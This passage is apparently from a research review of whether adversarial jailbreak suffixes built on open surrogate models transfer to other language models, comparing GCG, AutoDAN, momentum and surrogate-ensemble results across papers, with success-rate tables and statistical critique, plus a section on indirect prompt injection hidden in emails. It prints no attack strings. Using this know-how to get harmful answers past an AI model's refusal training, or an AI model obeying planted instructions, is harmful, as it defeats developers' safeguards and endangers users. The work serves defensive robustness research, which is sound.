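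Luck of this kind probably had little effect on the 2023 results, because PaLM-2 and both Claude models gave no harmful answers to the plain requests and the GPT models ran without randomness. Even the 2.1% on Claude 2, about eight of 388 requests, is a real but very small effect. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, though, because an earlier passage in the same paper gives different figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

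Zou and colleagues also tested open models that they hadn't used as surrogates. Success was close to 100% on several of them and clearly lower on ChatGLM-6B. Some of these models were easy to jailbreak even without an optimised suffix. On Pythia-12B, a plain instruction to start the answer agreeably worked almost every time, so an optimised suffix working there is weak evidence of transfer.

### A test on more models

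In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy reported much weaker transfer. They tested 13 open models and grouped them by type of safety training. Six, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were preference-optimised, meaning that developers had trained them for safety using judgements about which of two answers is better. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT, had learned to refuse mainly by imitating example answers.

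Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on each of the three surrogate combinations that had worked best in 2023. They judged responses with Llama-Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of phrase matching. They also subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix from its rate with one, and set any negative result to zero. Setting negative results to zero can only raise an average, so it can't explain why so many averages were low.

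The mean gain was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models for every combination of surrogates. Transfer to the models that weren't preference-optimised was unreliable. Suffixes built on Vicuna alone worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and two of the three combinations worked on MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the suffixes. This test was in one respect easier than the one in 2023, because Meade and colleagues scored the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to build them.

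GCG was not the cause of the inconsistent transfer. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred inconsistently when tested in the same way, and again did worst on the preference-optimised models. BEAST builds up a string token by token without gradients, while AutoDAN combines and mutates readable prompts.

Transfer may also have failed because Vicuna and Guanaco were the wrong surrogates for these targets. Meade and colleagues therefore built suffixes on the preference-optimised models themselves, singly and in pairs, and still found no consistent transfer. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. But these failures are little evidence about transfer where the suffixes hardly worked on their own surrogates, as was the case for many of them. Those built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4.0 points.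 Two of the three built on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful answers from either.

### How both papers can be right

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment under its original conditions. They used randomly chosen requests, a shorter search, 388 new test requests and phrase matching, and took the best of three suffixes for each model. Their transfer rates were similar to those of Zou and colleagues on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and the two Vicuna models, but they found no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The abstract of the 2023 paper named Llama-2-Chat among the affected models, but according to Meade and colleagues the paper reported no transfer rate for it.

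Because the original method reproduced the original results on the same models, Meade and colleagues concluded that the disagreement comes from their wider choice of targets, not from the judge or other details of the set-up. The Llama 2 result supports this. But the reproduction is a narrow check on transfer, because three of the four open models with matching results were surrogates in the same experiment, which leaves MPT-7B-Chat as the only transfer target among them.

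The two papers also summarised their results differently. Suppose three suffixes raise a target's rate of harmful answers by 60, 0 and 0 points. Reporting the best suffix gives a gain of 60 points, while reporting the mean gives 20. The best result is evidence that a transferable suffix exists, while the mean measures how reliably the search finds one. Meade and colleagues dispute that GCG reliably produces suffixes that transfer to preference-optimised models, but they explicitly don't claim that such transfer is impossible.

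Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which is also preference-optimised, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have patched GPT-4 in the meantime, since Zou and colleagues had shared their findings with the company before publication. Outsiders also can't see what filters are used with a closed model, and Meade and colleagues based none of their main conclusions on these two models.

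It is uncertain whether preference training itself makes models robust. In a controlled test, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once on example answers and once on preferences, and GCG broke both versions about equally fast. They suspect that the model or its training data was too small for preference training to work well, and suggest that data and scale may matter as well as the method. Among larger models, 100 steps of direct attack did not raise the attack's success rate on the preference-optimised Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, but raised it by 40 points or more on models trained on example answers. A high refusal rate was a poor guide to robustness, because one of the easily broken models, which had learned from Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, refused plain harmful requests nearly as often as the preference-optimised models did.

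The choice of judge also leaves some doubt. Llama-Guard is less likely than phrase matching to count a harmless reply as a successful attack, but it flags toxic text even when the text is unrelated to the request, and it doesn't check whether an answer would help the attacker.

### Suppressing refusals

Later work found stronger suffixes. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported that suffixes built using only Llama-3-8B, a preference-optimised open model, got harmful answers on 76% of requests to GPT-4o and 66% of requests to o3-mini, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Their search tries to weaken the internal activity that accompanies a refusal, as well as make an agreeing answer more likely.

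They built 50 strings, each on a single request, and chose the one that worked on the most of those 50 requests. They then tried it once on each of 50 new requests, with a newer version of Llama-Guard as the judge. The 76% and 66% are fairly strict counts because only one string was used, with one try per request. Counting a success when any of the 50 strings worked raised the rates to 86% and 78%.

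With 50 test requests, the margin of error on the 76% is about 12 percentage points either way. It is also unclear how much the target's answers guided the choice of string. Huang and colleagues define the best string separately for each pair of surrogate and target, which suggests that they compared the strings on the target itself, using up to 2,500 answers. But elsewhere they say the one-string test needs only 50 answers, which suggests that they didn't. If the target's answers did guide the choice, the result is not a pure transfer attack.

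The text an attack starts from affects its success rate even more than how successes are counted. Huang and colleagues added refusal suppression to both GCG and AutoDAN. Their headline rates come from AutoDAN, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt. The table compares success rates, in percent, for one string tried once.

| Attack built on Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
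| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GCG with refusal suppression | 86 | 30 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 |
| AutoDAN with refusal suppression | 90 | 52 | 76 |

On GPT-4o, AutoDAN reached 56% without refusal suppression, so an attacker who lacked the new technique could still achieve most of the 76% success rate. The two GCG rows give the closest comparison with the 2023 suffixes. In those rows, refusal suppression raised success on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%, a large improvement but still far below 76%. On o3-mini, none of the 50 plain GCG suffixes worked on any test request.

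Huang and colleagues also tried the same AutoDAN strings on HarmBench, a separate set of 200 harmful requests with its own judge. A single string worked on 56% of the requests with GPT-4o and 26% with GPT-4. When a request counted as a success if any of the 50 strings worked, the rates were 83% and 58%. They think their figures are too low, because the automatic judges missed some harmful answers written in other languages or in computer code. OpenAI's service for the o1 models also blocked some strings before they reached the model, so the o1 results partly measure that filter.

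The results on open models fit well with those of Meade and colleagues. GCG with refusal suppression reached success rates of 82% on a newer Vicuna and 90% on two versions of Mistral, but only 8% on Llama 2. A better search had not made Llama 2 much more vulnerable to suffixes optimised on other models.

Huang and colleagues also found that GCG's suffixes vary greatly in quality. Fewer than 10% transferred well across requests and models. On the newer Vicuna, the best transfer rate was 50% when each suffix was used only on the request it was built on, and 94% when the single best suffix was used on all 50. For one version of Mistral, the rates were 22% and 82%. These gains are somewhat overstated because the same 50 requests were used to choose the suffix and to score it. Still, if at most one suffix in ten transfers well, three independent runs would produce at least one such suffix no more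 than 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). An average over three suffixes, like that of Meade and colleagues, would then usually be low even if some suffixes transferred very well.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also found uneven transfer, using 100 suffixes per request built from different random starting points. Success depended on the request and the individual suffix as well as the model, and transfer between two models could be stronger in one direction than the other.

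### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests suggest that plain GCG suffixes rarely transfer to newer closed models. Luo and Han compared GCG with unaltered requests, allowing 15 tries for each and counting a success if any try worked. They used 100 requests and the HarmBench judge, and switched off extended reasoning in the target models. The figures are again percentages.

| Target | Plain request | With GCG suffix |
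|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 42 |
| Llama 3 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |

The 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 overstates the suffix's effect, which was a gain of 43 points over the middle column. On GPT-4o, the suffix added eight successes in 100 requests, which could be due to chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, it did no better than the plain request. Three later suffix attacks also did poorly, with success rates of 8% to 16% on GPT-4o and 2% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Adaptive, an attack that Luo and Han placed in the same group, reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o.

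Despite these low rates for suffixes, the models were still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. An attack that disguises the request with a fixed template, and needs no surrogate model, succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 tries, compared with 15 for the suffix attack, but undisguised requests succeeded in only 8% and 6% of cases even with 36 tries.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) also reports better transfer to an older model than to newer ones. A suffix built on Vicuna-7B worked on 82% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were higher than GCG's but still low. The 82% is probably a little high because the test set included the 25 requests used to build the suffix.

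Results for GPT-3.5 vary widely, even among papers from the same year. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an attack designed for transfer, but suffixes built on Vicuna-13B had a success rate of only 2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between 2% and 82% can't be attributed to any single cause, because the two papers used different search methods, requests and sizes of Vicuna, and OpenAI may also have changed the model between the tests. Du and colleagues got higher rates with Llama-3-8B as the surrogate: 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% on GPT-4.1 Mini. They didn't subtract the success rate for plain requests, so the suffixes may have contributed less than these full percentages.

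The clearest evidence on newer models comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page in the hope that a language model working for someone else will obey it. Hofer and colleagues surrounded such instructions with GCG strings built on the open model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They built some strings for one task and others to work across many tasks. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the action, such as sending an email, which a program could check without a judge. The table gives success rates in percent.

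| Target | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The strings were roughly a third to three quarters as successful on other Qwen models as on Qwen3-4B, and had almost no success on models from other companies, apart from a small effect on Gemini. Hofer and colleagues chose cases in which the strings had already worked on Qwen3-4B, so the failures on other models were failures of transfer, unlike some of the failures Meade and colleagues found with Llama 2.

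The rates within the family may overstate what the optimised strings contributed, because Hofer and colleagues didn't subtract the success rate of the instruction alone from the transfer results. On Qwen3-4B, a bare instruction with no optimised string worked about 25% of the time in one of the four task areas, 20% in another, and almost never in the other two. It is also unclear how well the findings apply to jailbreaks, because obeying a planted instruction to send a harmless email is a different failure from answering a request that the developer trained the model to refuse. GPT-5 was also hard to hijack with another method, which used GPT-5 itself to write and refine the hidden instructions with direct feedback from the target and succeeded in under 5% of attempts.

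Other optimised attacks seem to transfer better than GCG strings. *JailBound* (2026) optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, though it does not present them as suffixes, and tried them unchanged on other models. Average success was 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include any requests on which the starting prompts would have worked before optimisation, so they aren't directly comparable with gains over a baseline. They still suggest that the low rates for GCG strings reflect a weakness of that kind of attack more than a general limit on transfer.

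Evidence on the most advanced closed models is thin, partly because attacks on them often fail. Luo and Han left these models out of their main experiments because pilot runs had near-zero success. They also cite the cost and the possibility that companies apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Published comparisons may therefore lean towards older and weaker targets, which would overstate how well suffixes transfer to the best-protected systems.

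### Transfer to a defended copy of the same model

A suffix can fail to transfer even to a modified version of the model it was built on. Du and colleagues defended Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B by training a small set of added weights for each, leaving the original weights unchanged. The training turns certain rare tokens into traps that draw in an attacker's search. Suffixes built on the original models worked well on those models, but their success rate fell to zero on all three defended versions.

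In the opposite direction, suffixes built on some of the defended models still had a limited effect on the original models. Du and colleagues describe transfer as near zero in both directions, which somewhat understates this effect.

Their definition of success also makes the defence look stronger than it is. They count an attack as a failure if the model gives a harmful answer but the suffix contains one of the planted tokens, reasoning that the defender can then trace it. In their direct tests on the defended models, the attack designed for transfer obtained 91 harmful answers, but none counted as a success because all 91 suffixes contained planted tokens. This probably matters little for suffixes built on the original models, which would contain the planted tokens only by chance. A small amount of extra training does seem to have been enough to stop those suffixes from transferring. Adversarially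 trained image classifiers similarly resisted attacks from undefended surrogates, although some of those attacks still succeeded.

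## Did attacking several surrogates at once help with language models?

Attacking several surrogates at once raised transfer between image classifiers about as much as momentum did. It is harder to tell how much using several surrogates helps adversarial suffixes transfer, partly because papers on language models use "ensemble" to mean two different things.

In a surrogate ensemble, the attacker optimises one suffix on several models. But "ensemble" can also mean a collection of finished attacks that the attacker tries in turn, counting a success if any of them works. The figures that Zou and colleagues label "ensemble", such as 86.6% on GPT-3.5, use this second meaning. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024) uses the word in the same way for attacks that involve no surrogate. It tested reversible rewritings of a request, such as simple ciphers, on Claude and GPT-4o models.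 Many rewritings did poorly on their own, but on every model, trying them all jailbroke a much larger share of requests than the best single rewriting did.

The gain from trying several attacks comes from their succeeding on different requests. If two attacks each work on 30% of requests, trying both works on 30% if those requests are the same and 60% if they don't overlap. This gain doesn't show whether a suffix built on four models transfers better than a suffix built on one, which is the comparison the image experiments made for perturbations.

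### The tokenizer problem

ImageNet classifiers score the same 1,000 categories, so an attacker can average their logits category by category. Dong and colleagues found this the most effective way to combine surrogates in their tests. A language model has a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and vocabularies differ between models. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) count 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 151,643 for Qwen. Only 12% of Llama 3's tokens exist in Llama 2's vocabulary, so most of Llama 3's logits have no counterpart in Llama 2 to average with.

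The input side has a similar problem. GCG's gradient is a table with a row for each position in the suffix and a column for each token that could go there. Models with different tokenizers produce tables with different columns, and the number of rows also differs if they split the same suffix into different numbers of tokens. Image attacks avoid this problem because every classifier receives the same grid of pixels, apart from resizing.

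Zou and colleagues added up the losses of their surrogates, which is easy because each model's loss is a single number. They also had to add up the gradients that suggest token swaps, which is straightforward only when the models share a tokenizer. Their surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, share one because both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. The image ensembles of 2016 and 2017, by contrast, mixed different architectures.

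Adding losses was the least effective of the three methods for images, but the likely reason may not apply to suffixes. An untargeted image attack raises the loss on the correct label, and that loss is most sensitive on the surrogate the attack is already closest to fooling. A suffix attack lowers the loss on a chosen reply that agrees to the request. Suppose one surrogate gives that reply a probability of 5% and another gives it 90%. A swap that raises the first to 10% lowers the total loss by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while a swap that raises the second to 95% lowers it by only 0.05. The search would therefore favour the swap that helps with the more resistant model, as an attacker hoping for transfer would want.

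### Adding Guanaco to Vicuna

The 2023 paper includes one comparison between a smaller and a larger set of surrogates. The table gives success rates in percent on 388 requests.

| Target | Two Vicuna models | Two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 47.4 | +13.1 |
| GPT-4 | 34.5 | 29.1 | −5.4 |
| Claude 1 | 2.6 | 37.6 | +35.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
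| PaLM-2 | 31.7 | 36.1 | +4.4 |

The larger set did better on four of the five targets, but most of the net gain came from Claude 1. The improvement on Claude 2 was about seven requests.

The Vicuna column shows the better of two suffixes, while the other column comes from a single suffix. This favours the smaller set, so the comparison may understate the benefit of adding Guanaco. But one suffix is very little evidence, since Huang and colleagues found that fewer than one GCG suffix in ten transferred well. Chance differences between searches could explain even the 35-point gain on Claude 1, as well as the loss on GPT-4. A fair test would build many suffixes on each set and compare the averages.

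Adding Guanaco also changed both the number of surrogates and the variety of their fine-tuning. Another result from Zou and colleagues suggests that the choice of surrogates matters. They compared suffixes built on different surrogates, and the one with the highest average success on a group of closed models came from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers.

Using four surrogates did not prevent overfitting either. During the search on Vicuna and Guanaco, success on closed models rose over the first half and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. Iterative image attacks had behaved in much the same way with one surrogate. The four models all descend from LLaMA, so they may be too similar to keep the attack from overfitting to quirks they share.

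### More surrogates, related models

Meade and colleagues tested three sets of surrogates: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. Adding surrogates did not help on the preference-optimised targets. They mention transfer to Koala-7B only for the two sets without Guanaco, so the largest set doesn't seem to have done better on easier targets either.

This is a weak test of ensembling for two reasons. Meade and colleagues gave every search the same maximum running time, and each step takes longer with four models than with one, so the larger sets probably got fewer steps. The same tokenizer problem as in 2023 also prevented them from combining Gemma or Starling with the other preference-optimised models. Of their five sets with more than one model, four paired two versions of the same model, and the fifth combined Vicuna with Guanaco.

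A joint search can also fail to find suffixes that work on its own surrogates. *AmpleGCG* (2024) describes a suffix generator trained on data from large GCG searches that kept every successful candidate. Separate searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B produced working suffixes on both models for 318 requests. A joint search on the two models, which kept only suffixes that worked on both, yielded training examples for just 186 requests. Most of the joint Llama 2 searches by Meade and colleagues had likewise failed on their own surrogates.

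Ensemble attacks on image models usually fool their own surrogates, but a joint search for a jailbreak suffix may be too weak to find one that works on several language models at once. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against ensembles.

The loss also predicts an attack's success less reliably in text than in images. A model can open with the agreeing sentence and then refuse, so a suffix with a low total loss might jailbreak none of the surrogates. On Llama 2, Nurlanov and colleagues raised their success rate from 42% to about 80%, mostly by keeping a varied selection of strings from the search and testing which ones got harmful answers.

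Some papers use several surrogates without checking whether this helps. *ASETF* (2024) calls joint training a common way to improve transfer and builds each suffix on Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B together. With a GPT model as judge, the suffixes worked on 59% of requests with Vicuna-13B, 32% with Llama2-13B and 39% with ChatGLM3-6B. Those rates are fairly high, but two of the three targets are larger versions of the surrogates. The paper doesn't give results for suffixes built on one surrogate, so we can't tell how much the second contributed.

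### Combining models with different tokenizers

Nurlanov and colleagues avoided the tokenizer problem by searching without gradients. Their method makes random token swaps, then splits the resulting text with each surrogate's own tokenizer. It adds up the surrogates' losses, giving more weight to those that the suffix hasn't yet jailbroken. This is the same loss averaging used in the image attacks, except that the weights change during the search.

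Suffix attacks seem to work almost as well without the gradient. A bare version of the random search had a 42% success rate on Llama 2, compared with 45% for GCG with the same computing budget, a difference within the margin of error. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that random proposals did at least as well as gradient-based ones in their tests. The need for a shared tokenizer therefore comes from GCG more than from suffix attacks in general.

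Nurlanov and colleagues then built suffixes on nine sets of surrogates and tested them on three closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 70.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 | 51.2 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
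| Vicuna and Qwen | 78.0 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

The table gives the best evidence here that surrogate ensembles help with language models. It covers every combination of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen, so success rates can be averaged by the number of surrogates used. On Gemini, the average success rate rises from 19.5% with one surrogate to 38.2% with two and 51.2% with all three. On GPT-3.5, it rises from 63.4% to 75.6% and then 82.9%. Using all three also beat the best single surrogate by 19.5 percentage points on Gemini and 12.2 on GPT-3.5.

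On GPT-4, the same three averages are 11.4%, 13.0% and 12.2%, which is no real improvement. Nurlanov and colleagues nevertheless state that more diverse surrogates consistently improve transfer, citing a rise on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. That rise came from replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the set of three. The same replacement lowered success by 21.9 points on GPT-3.5 and by 9.7 points on Gemini. Adding Llama 3 to Vicuna and Qwen also lowered transfer to GPT-3.5, from 78.0% to 61.0%, so an extra surrogate can reduce transfer.

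All these rates are multiples of 1/41, which implies there were only 41 test requests. The improvement on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% is then an increase from five requests to nine. Even the gain on Gemini over the best single surrogate, from 13 requests to 21, could partly be luck.

The design also favoured the larger sets, because searches on several models could run for more steps than searches on one. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer search. Nurlanov and colleagues also tried up to 20 strings per request, so their experiment mixes the two meanings of "ensemble". On GPT-3.5, the suffixes built on Vicuna or Llama 3 alone did worse than plain requests did within 15 tries in Luo and Han's tests. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, though it doesn't undermine the comparison between sets.

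### Do different tokenizers matter in themselves?

Nurlanov and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that combining models with different tokenizers is the key to transfer. Vicuna and Qwen, which have different tokenizers, did no better together on GPT-4 or Gemini than Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share one, and their advantage on GPT-3.5 was three requests. Llama 2 and Qwen, which also have different tokenizers, did better, but they were also the two strongest single surrogates on GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 was the strongest on Gemini.

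The improvement on GPT-4 from adding Llama 3 doesn't support the conclusion either, because Qwen was already in the set and its tokenizer splits the suffixes into almost exactly the same tokens as Llama 3's. If the improvement was real, Llama 3 must have contributed something other than a new way of tokenizing them.

The paper's other evidence is a measure of how many of a suffix's tokens stay the same when a different model's tokenizer splits it. The average was 84.0% for suffixes built on several models and 81.1% for those built on one. Most of that difference comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a surrogate nor a target in the transfer tests. Without it, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%. Suffixes whose tokens change less between tokenizers may well transfer better, but a one-point difference is too small to explain the much larger gains on GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

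The choice of surrogate may matter more than its tokenizer. On Gemini, success with a single surrogate ranged from 4.9% for Vicuna to 31.7% for Llama 2, a wider gap than between the best single surrogate and the set of three. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, a less strictly trained model, than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. A suffix that can overcome strong refusal training may also work more easily against weaker training. If so, adding an easily jailbroken model to a set would not help much. Adding Vicuna, the weakest single surrogate on Gemini, to Llama 2 and Qwen did raise success there, but only by two requests.

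Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* that the choice of surrogate made almost no difference. They built each suffix on either Llama 2 or Vicuna alone and tested the suffixes on the same four other models.

| Target | Built on Llama 2 | Built on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| MPT | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Falcon | 20.5 | 24.5 |
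| GPT-3.5 | 21.0 | 20.0 |

The success rates depend far more on the target than on the surrogate. A second surrogate could still help, because the two sets of suffixes may work on different requests even when their totals are similar. Biswas and colleagues didn't build suffixes on both surrogates together. They also didn't subtract the success rate of requests without a suffix, which may explain some of the differences between targets.

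### Failed, or barely tested?

The image experiments were convincing because they combined varied classifiers, held each one out in turn as the target, and compared the result with attacks on single classifiers.

No experiment on suffixes described here comes close to that. Meade and colleagues tested many targets and repeated their searches, but their surrogates were closely related. Nurlanov and colleagues used more varied surrogates, but they tested few requests, ran unequal searches and attacked models that are now old. Neither study averaged logits. This is possible in principle for models with the same tokenizer, since they share a list of output tokens, but the surrogates would again be mostly closely related models.

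The evidence on newer targets comes from attacks built on a single surrogate. In 2026, *TAO-Attack* followed the 2023 procedure for a universal suffix but used only Vicuna-7B. Hofer and colleagues built their strings on Qwen3-4B alone, so their failures on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't show how a mixed ensemble would perform. Targeted attacks on image models had similarly low transfer rates before anyone combined surrogates.

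Surrogate ensembles have therefore barely been tested on language models in the form that worked for images. The limited evidence suggests they can help on weaker targets, but gives no good reason to expect the same gains on well-defended ones. Even if they could help there, the attacker would first need a search that reliably finds one suffix that jailbreaks several well-trained surrogates, and the Llama 2 results suggest this is difficult.

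## Did momentum and other image-attack techniques help with language models?

Image attackers adopted momentum to stop long searches from overfitting to the surrogate. Adversarial suffixes seem to have a similar problem. When Zou and colleagues ran their search on four models, transfer rose and then fell even though the surrogate loss did not get worse. They kept the suffix with the lowest surrogate loss after 500 steps, and noted that stopping earlier would sometimes have improved transfer. Their 2023 success rates may therefore understate what the method could do.

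Overfitting to the surrogate works somewhat differently in image attacks and in GCG. Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps in an image attack but kept the total permitted change the same, so extra steps only let the attack follow the surrogate's loss more closely. GCG swaps one token per step, so a suffix has barely changed after the first few steps, and part of the early rise in transfer is the attack starting to work. Only the later fall in transfer looks like overfitting, and Zou and colleagues show it for a single search.

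Image attacks that used momentum kept transferring well as the number of steps grew. If jailbreak suffixes overfit for the same reason image attacks do, momentum should help them transfer too.

### Momentum in the search for suffixes

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, cited Dong and colleagues and added momentum to GCG, calling the result MAC (momentum accelerated GCG). They mainly wanted to speed up the attack, since a standard GCG run can take tens of minutes for one request, but they also measured transfer.

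GCG shortlists token swaps using the gradient of the loss L at the current suffix. MAC uses a running average of past and present gradients instead:

gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) · ∇L(xₜ)

The MI-FGSM formula instead divides each new gradient by its size and adds it at full weight. For any decay factor μ below 1, the two rules would rank the tokens in nearly the same order, because the factor 1 − μ shrinks every new gradient equally. But MI-FGSM starts its record at zero, while MAC starts with the first gradient already in the record, so MAC gives that gradient extra weight for a while. The table shows each gradient's share of the record at step three when μ = 0.6, assuming all three gradients are the same size.

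| | First gradient | Second gradient | Third gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image formula | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| MAC | 36% | 24% | 40% |

This difference soon fades, and by step ten the first gradient makes up only 1% of MAC's record. The lack of normalisation could matter for longer. In MAC's published algorithm, a gradient ten times as large as those that follow would outweigh each new gradient for the next four steps.

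Zhang and Wei tried decay factors from 0.2 to 0.8 and got the best overall results at 0.6, whereas image attacks did best at around 1.0. They could not have used 1.0, because their running average would then give new gradients no weight. Still, success on Vicuna was already lower at 0.8 than at 0.6, so a shorter memory does seem to suit suffixes. One possible reason is that swapping a token can change the effect of all the others, which would make old gradients go out of date faster than when pixel values change slightly.

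Momentum also has less influence on the outcome in GCG than in image attacks. In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradients determine which way every pixel moves, while in MAC they only affect the shortlist of candidate tokens. Hofer and colleagues found that random proposals did at least as well as gradient-based ones, so a better shortlist may not help much.

Momentum made almost no difference on single requests. With μ = 0.6, the success rate rose from 75.0% to 76.0% on Vicuna-7B and from 83.8% to 87.2% on Mistral-7B. The average number of steps on Vicuna fell from 12.62 to 12.55.

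Momentum seemed to help more when a single suffix had to work on many requests. Zhang and Wei built each suffix on 20 requests, tested it on 100 that included those 20, and repeated this with five different sets of 20. With momentum, average success rose from 38.1% to 48.6% on Vicuna and from 58.7% to 61.9% on Mistral. But the Vicuna results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.66 points without momentum and 14.97 with it. If the runs are independent, the 10.5-point gain on Vicuna is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The smaller gain on Mistral is better supported, at about 2.7 times its standard error, although Zhang and Wei chose the best of four decay factors.

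The baseline in this experiment was also weaker than the original method. Zou and colleagues add up the gradients of several requests at each step, whereas Zhang and Wei use one request at a time, which they list as a limitation. Their baseline therefore bases each shortlist on a single request. Momentum adds gradients from earlier requests, which provides some of the averaging that the original method already did. Adding momentum to the original method might therefore help much less.

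### Did momentum improve transfer?

To test transfer, Zhang and Wei took the most successful suffixes built on Vicuna and tried them on Mistral, and vice versa. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns show the rate with the attack minus the rate without it.

| Target | No attack | GCG | MAC | GCG above no attack | MAC above no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.0 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
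| Mistral | 42.5 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

Momentum raised the success rate by 1.0 point on Vicuna and 5.3 points on Mistral, a relative increase of about a tenth on both models. Subtracting the no-attack rate gives a fairer measure of what the suffixes contributed. The gains in points stay the same, but the suffixes' effect grew by about an eighth on Vicuna and became two and a half times as large on Mistral. The large ratio on Mistral comes from comparing two small numbers.

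Zhang and Wei gave no error bars for these results. If a single suffix is tested on 100 requests and its success rate is near 50%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction. Success rates can also vary widely between suffixes. So the one-point gain on Vicuna is no evidence of better transfer, and the gain on Mistral is weak evidence.

Zhang and Wei's use of phrase matching to identify jailbreaks adds further doubt, because it can count a confused reply as a success. They acknowledge that the method is controversial but argue that it still allows a fair comparison, which is true only if both attacks produce confused replies equally often.

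Momentum mainly improved the transfer of image attacks, which already succeeded on the surrogate close to 100% of the time. With suffixes, the largest gain was on a surrogate, and the gains in transfer were smaller. Momentum may therefore help GCG search, but there is little sign that it reduces overfitting. A direct test would measure transfer throughout a long search, with and without momentum, as Dong and colleagues did for images. Zhang and Wei measured transfer only for the best suffixes.

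Zhang and Wei did find one large and unexpected benefit of momentum, which was resistance to a perplexity filter. The filter, which blocks text that is very improbable under a language model, cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 72.7% to 28.0% but MAC's only from 86.1% to 76.0%. They infer that momentum produces more probable suffixes. But if these figures come from the same five runs as before, most of the gap could be due to two or three suffixes that fell just on one side of the filter's threshold.

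### Using image techniques to improve the gradient

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) borrowed two other techniques from image attacks. They chose techniques that had worked well on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in their own 2023 benchmark of image-transfer methods. They mainly wanted to improve the search on a single model, and they tested transfer to other models as a secondary goal.

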